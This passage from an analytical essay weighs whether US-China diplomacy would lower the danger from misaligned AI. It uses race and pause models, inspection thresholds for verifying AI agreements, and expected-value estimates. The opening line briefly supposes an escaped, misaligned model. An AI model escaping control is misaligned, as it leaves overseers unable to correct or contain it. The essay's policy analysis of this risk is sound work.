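Some AI diplomacy does not meet even the broad test. The US-China alert channel, for example, might prevent a war, but it would not make an escaped model any better aligned.

A government or charity deciding whether to spend money on diplomacy needs to know how much it would reduce the danger from misaligned AI and how much it would cost, and neither depends on the choice of definition.

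### Great-power war as a risk factor

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to compare indirect work such as diplomacy with direct work. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he separates existential risks, which could themselves destroy humanity or its long-term potential, from risk factors, which make those risks larger. He measures a risk factor by how far the total existential risk would fall if that factor were removed.

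Ord's main example is war between great powers. He put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and guessed that removing any chance of such a war would cut it by about a tenth, or 1.7 percentage points, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. The risk from asteroids is far below 1%, so easing tension between the United States and China might do more for human survival than tracking asteroids.

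This estimate doesn't measure how much diplomacy would help with alignment. It is a rough guess that covers every kind of danger, including engineered diseases, and it assumes a risk factor is removed entirely, which no diplomat can do. Risk factors also overlap, so adding up the benefits of removing each one would count some benefits twice.

Ord called the idea dangerous because almost any good cause, such as better education, might reduce existential risk a little. People could use the idea to justify whatever they already wanted to do, and neglect more targeted work. A good argument for diplomacy therefore has to explain how talks between governments would affect the AI systems that developers build.

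### An argument in four premises

1. Tension between states lowers safety effort.
2. More safety effort makes misaligned systems less likely.
3. Diplomacy can lower the tension or weaken its effect on safety effort.
4. The gain is worth the cost.

One objection to the claim that tension lowers safety effort is that companies would race anyway. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord describes a race that began between OpenAI and DeepMind, later included Anthropic, and in 2023 became a race between the largest companies on Earth. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three labs run a 75% risk of catastrophe without any foreign competitor. Better relations between governments would not reduce the commercial prize.

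But a foreign competitor limits what a government can do about its own companies. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan takes the common rule that would cut the labs' risk to 6% and adds a foreign follower that keeps racing. The follower overtakes the labs after about 14 months. To keep the lead, the labs' best option is to spend a fixed 2.5% of their computing power on capability research. The total risk is then 57%, more than half of it from the follower.

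Foreign rivalry could make strict regulation much less useful even if it has little effect on a company's testing schedule. If diplomacy brought the trailing country under the same rule, the leading country could be far stricter at home. Diplomacy helps in this way only if the leading country's government wants a strict rule.

More safety effort plausibly improves alignment, but nobody has measured the effect well. In Gan's models, a year of safety research at the labs' usual level cuts the monthly danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. Gan chose that rate to fit a forecasting group's judgement, not experimental results. Extra effort will add little if alignment turns out to be easy, or if today's methods can't work on much more capable systems.

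Safer technology can also lead developers to take more risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much of the benefit this would cancel. If safety research became twice as productive and the labs didn't change their speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 32%. But the labs would speed up in response, so the risk would fall only to 44%. Across the cases in the paper, this response cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

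In this model, risk compensation shrinks the benefit of safety research but doesn't reverse it. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, it can reverse the benefit when hostility is moderate. A shared limit on development speed would prevent the problem, because labs couldn't respond to safety gains by going faster. Diplomats therefore have a reason to pair shared safety research with such a limit.

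### Three levers

Diplomats could try to reduce enmity, give each side better information about the other, or bind both to a common rule.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. The United States and China are unlikely to merge their AI programmes. However, they can reduce enmity without liking each other, because enmity in the race models means how bad a rival's safe victory would be. A credible promise that the winner would share the benefits, or would not use its AI to disarm the loser, would make defeat less frightening.

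Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other diplomatic proposals fail. Such research would make whoever deploys superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it. This could reduce the danger even if the two governments remained as hostile as before.

Better information can make AI development less safe, because hostile rivals that learn they are close in capability may both cut precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when enmity is low and a team can greatly improve its chance of winning by skipping precautions. They suggest encouraging teams to keep it private when enmity is high or when winning depends more on capability.

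The type of information matters too. American officials might hurry if they learned that a Chinese model was only weeks behind, but relax if they learned that China wasn't trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues note that neither country has imposed the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story about a race takes hold. Talks that corrected a false belief about a race could be an easy way to increase safety effort, but only if each government believed what the other told it.

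A shared rule could reduce the danger most, but it is also the most demanding option, because both governments would have to prefer a limit to a race and then keep to the limit.

### Would governments choose to pause?

In the pause-or-race model by Roussel and colleagues, let C be how bad a catastrophe would be, compared with how good a safe victory would be. A state is willing to pause alongside a rival that is also pausing if

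$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1 - e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)q - 1$$

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and s is the safety level of a state that races, set here to 0.85. A larger σ makes the race less predictable, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. When W is 1 and σ is 0.1, the right-hand side is about 5.2q − 1.

For equal rivals, q is 0.5, which gives the lower threshold of 1.6. Below 1.6, reassurance doesn't help, because each state would race even if it were certain that the other had paused. Diplomacy helps most between 1.6 and the upper threshold of 8.9, where the two governments need only convince each other that they will pause. Above 8.9, both pause without diplomacy.

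A large lead changes this. Suppose one state has a 90% chance of winning if both make the same choice. This leader will always join a mutual pause because it is so likely to win, and it will pause alone once C reaches about 1. The laggard won't join until C reaches 3.7. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

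Diplomats could try to get the laggard to pause by making losing less harmful. If the winner's advantage were half as large, the laggard's threshold would drop from 3.7 to 1.3. An offer to share the benefits of safe AI might therefore achieve more than an appeal to shared danger.

The model may overstate the benefits of a pause. If both states pause, one of them still wins and its AI is perfectly safe, so a pause amounts to slow, flawless development. A real moratorium might only postpone the race, and the two countries could resume it without having solved alignment.

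Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would raise C. They cite open letters from researchers, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, new safety institutes and a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. They also cite President Biden's order on AI safety, which President Trump has since revoked. The model depends on how decision-makers in Washington and Beijing weigh catastrophe against defeat, and polls are only indirect evidence of that.

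### How long could an agreement last?

Once two countries have agreed to pause, either could secretly resume. Gan works out how much inspection it would take to deter them. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks the agreement without an answer gets 3.2, while a rival that keeps waiting gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat ends up with 1.0. When the chance of this is p, cheating doesn't pay if

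$$2.5 \ge 1.0p + 3.2(1-p)$$

This requires p to be at least 0.32. Inspectors can therefore make cheating a bad bet without catching most cheats, which partly answers the objection that countries would break any agreement. But if a government cheated anyway when p was 0.32, its secret programme would have a 68% chance of succeeding. Officials who want near certainty would need far more inspection than the agreement is worth to them.

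Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it won't accept inspections that reduce its payoff by more than that. At the start of the pause, they reduce it by 0.86. However, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats could catch up with the paused leader sooner. Catching up takes 12 months at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors then have less time to detect cheating and must work harder, and by the end of the second year inspections reduce each country's payoff by 1.8. Both countries would then rather race than accept the inspections.

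| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It never starts |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Both do the same safety research, with checks | 25.5 |
| The follower relies less on copying and has about twice the research speed of its own | 8.0 |

Gan invented the payoffs, so these dates show which factors affect how long an agreement lasts, but don't predict how long a real one would last. They are still a reason for caution about ambitious proposals. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", for example, would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any agreement in the table.

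The example also helps answer the objection that a secure lead would protect people better than an agreement. A 12-month pause for safety research cuts the risk from 80% to 29% if the leader pauses alone, and only slightly further, to 27%, if both countries pause. The leader would be overtaken if it paused alone for longer, but a mutual pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months to 2.3%. An agreement is therefore most valuable if alignment needs more time than the lead provides.

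These figures again apply only if the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the other country goes on to reach the same level of AI, the risk with a 24-month mutual pause is 79% instead of 7%. An agreement would therefore also have to cover what the second country does after the first one succeeds.

A very dangerous race can make an agreement harder to enforce. The payoffs above assume risks below 80%. If the example instead uses a risk of 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter the rival. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

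Inspectors would face practical problems too. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, but leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what should happen after a violation. Its claim that inspectors could detect a site with the power of 10,000 H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip, rests on a single analysis, and it acknowledges that active concealment needs more study. Inspectors might also learn secrets unrelated to the agreement, a risk that Gan's example leaves out. According to Rendall and colleagues, better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and then counting chips would no longer be enough.

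### What might the gain be worth?

A rough calculation shows how quickly a large benefit in a model can shrink. In the two-team race model by Armstrong and colleagues, when both teams know each other's capabilities, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk of disaster from 67% to 42%. That is a gain of 25 percentage points. Now assume that a diplomatic effort has a 10% chance of halving enmity, and that only a third of the pressure to race comes from abroad. The expected gain is

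$$25 \times 0.10 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

Without the adjustment for domestic competition, the gain would be 2.5 points. The 10% and the third are assumptions, not estimates, and risk may not fall in proportion to foreign pressure. The gain also depends on what the teams know. If each knew only its own capability, halving enmity would lower the risk by 11 points, and the gain under the same assumptions would be about 0.4 points.

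The 67% starting risk also comes from a simple model. Halving enmity removes three eighths of that risk, so under the same two assumptions diplomacy removes about 1.25% of the actual risk, whatever it is. If the real chance of an AI catastrophe were 10%, diplomacy would lower it by an eighth of a percentage point, or one in 800. That reduction isn't trivial. For comparison, Ord told 80,000 Hours that the existential risk from climate change was about one in 1,000 over the century, though not every AI catastrophe would be existential.

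A funder can take credit only for what its own money adds. If a grant raised the chance of success from 10% to 10.1%, it would lower the risk of catastrophe by about one in 80,000. Whether the grant is worth making depends on its size and on what else the money could do.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, thousands of people in governments, think tanks and universities already work on war, and reducing the risk of a great-power war seems very difficult. But the field badly needs experts who understand both geopolitics and the dangers of advanced AI. Another person who can design an inspection that both governments would accept may therefore contribute more than another general campaign for peace. This specialised work also avoids much of the vagueness that Ord worries about.

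Concessions could be a far bigger drawback than spending on salaries. If China agreed to a pause in exchange for advanced chips, its developers could do more research of their own, and a secret programme could catch up sooner. In the last row of the table, a change like this cuts the life of the agreement from almost 19 months to 8. The trade might still be worthwhile if it secured a limit with inspections, but it would be a bad trade for a statement of principles.

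Talks can also make people complacent. Rendall and colleagues observe that the absence of nuclear war has led governments to behave as if deterrence will never fail. A friendly summit could make governments similarly complacent about AI, especially if legislators put off domestic safety rules because they think the two presidents are handling the problem. Governments could reduce this danger by passing those rules while the talks continue, which would also restrain companies that race for commercial reasons.

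Some supporters of a secure lead also want diplomacy, but later. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States get ahead first and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China wouldn't start a war to prevent an American victory and that Washington would still care about a safety regime once it had won. Waiting also uses up the period in which neither side has much to gain by cheating.

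Money spent on diplomacy could instead fund technical research that makes alignment cheaper. Such research doesn't require the Chinese government's consent, and it weakens the incentive to cut corners whether the competitor is Chinese or American. Unlike this research, though, a diplomatic agreement could give developers more time if they need it.
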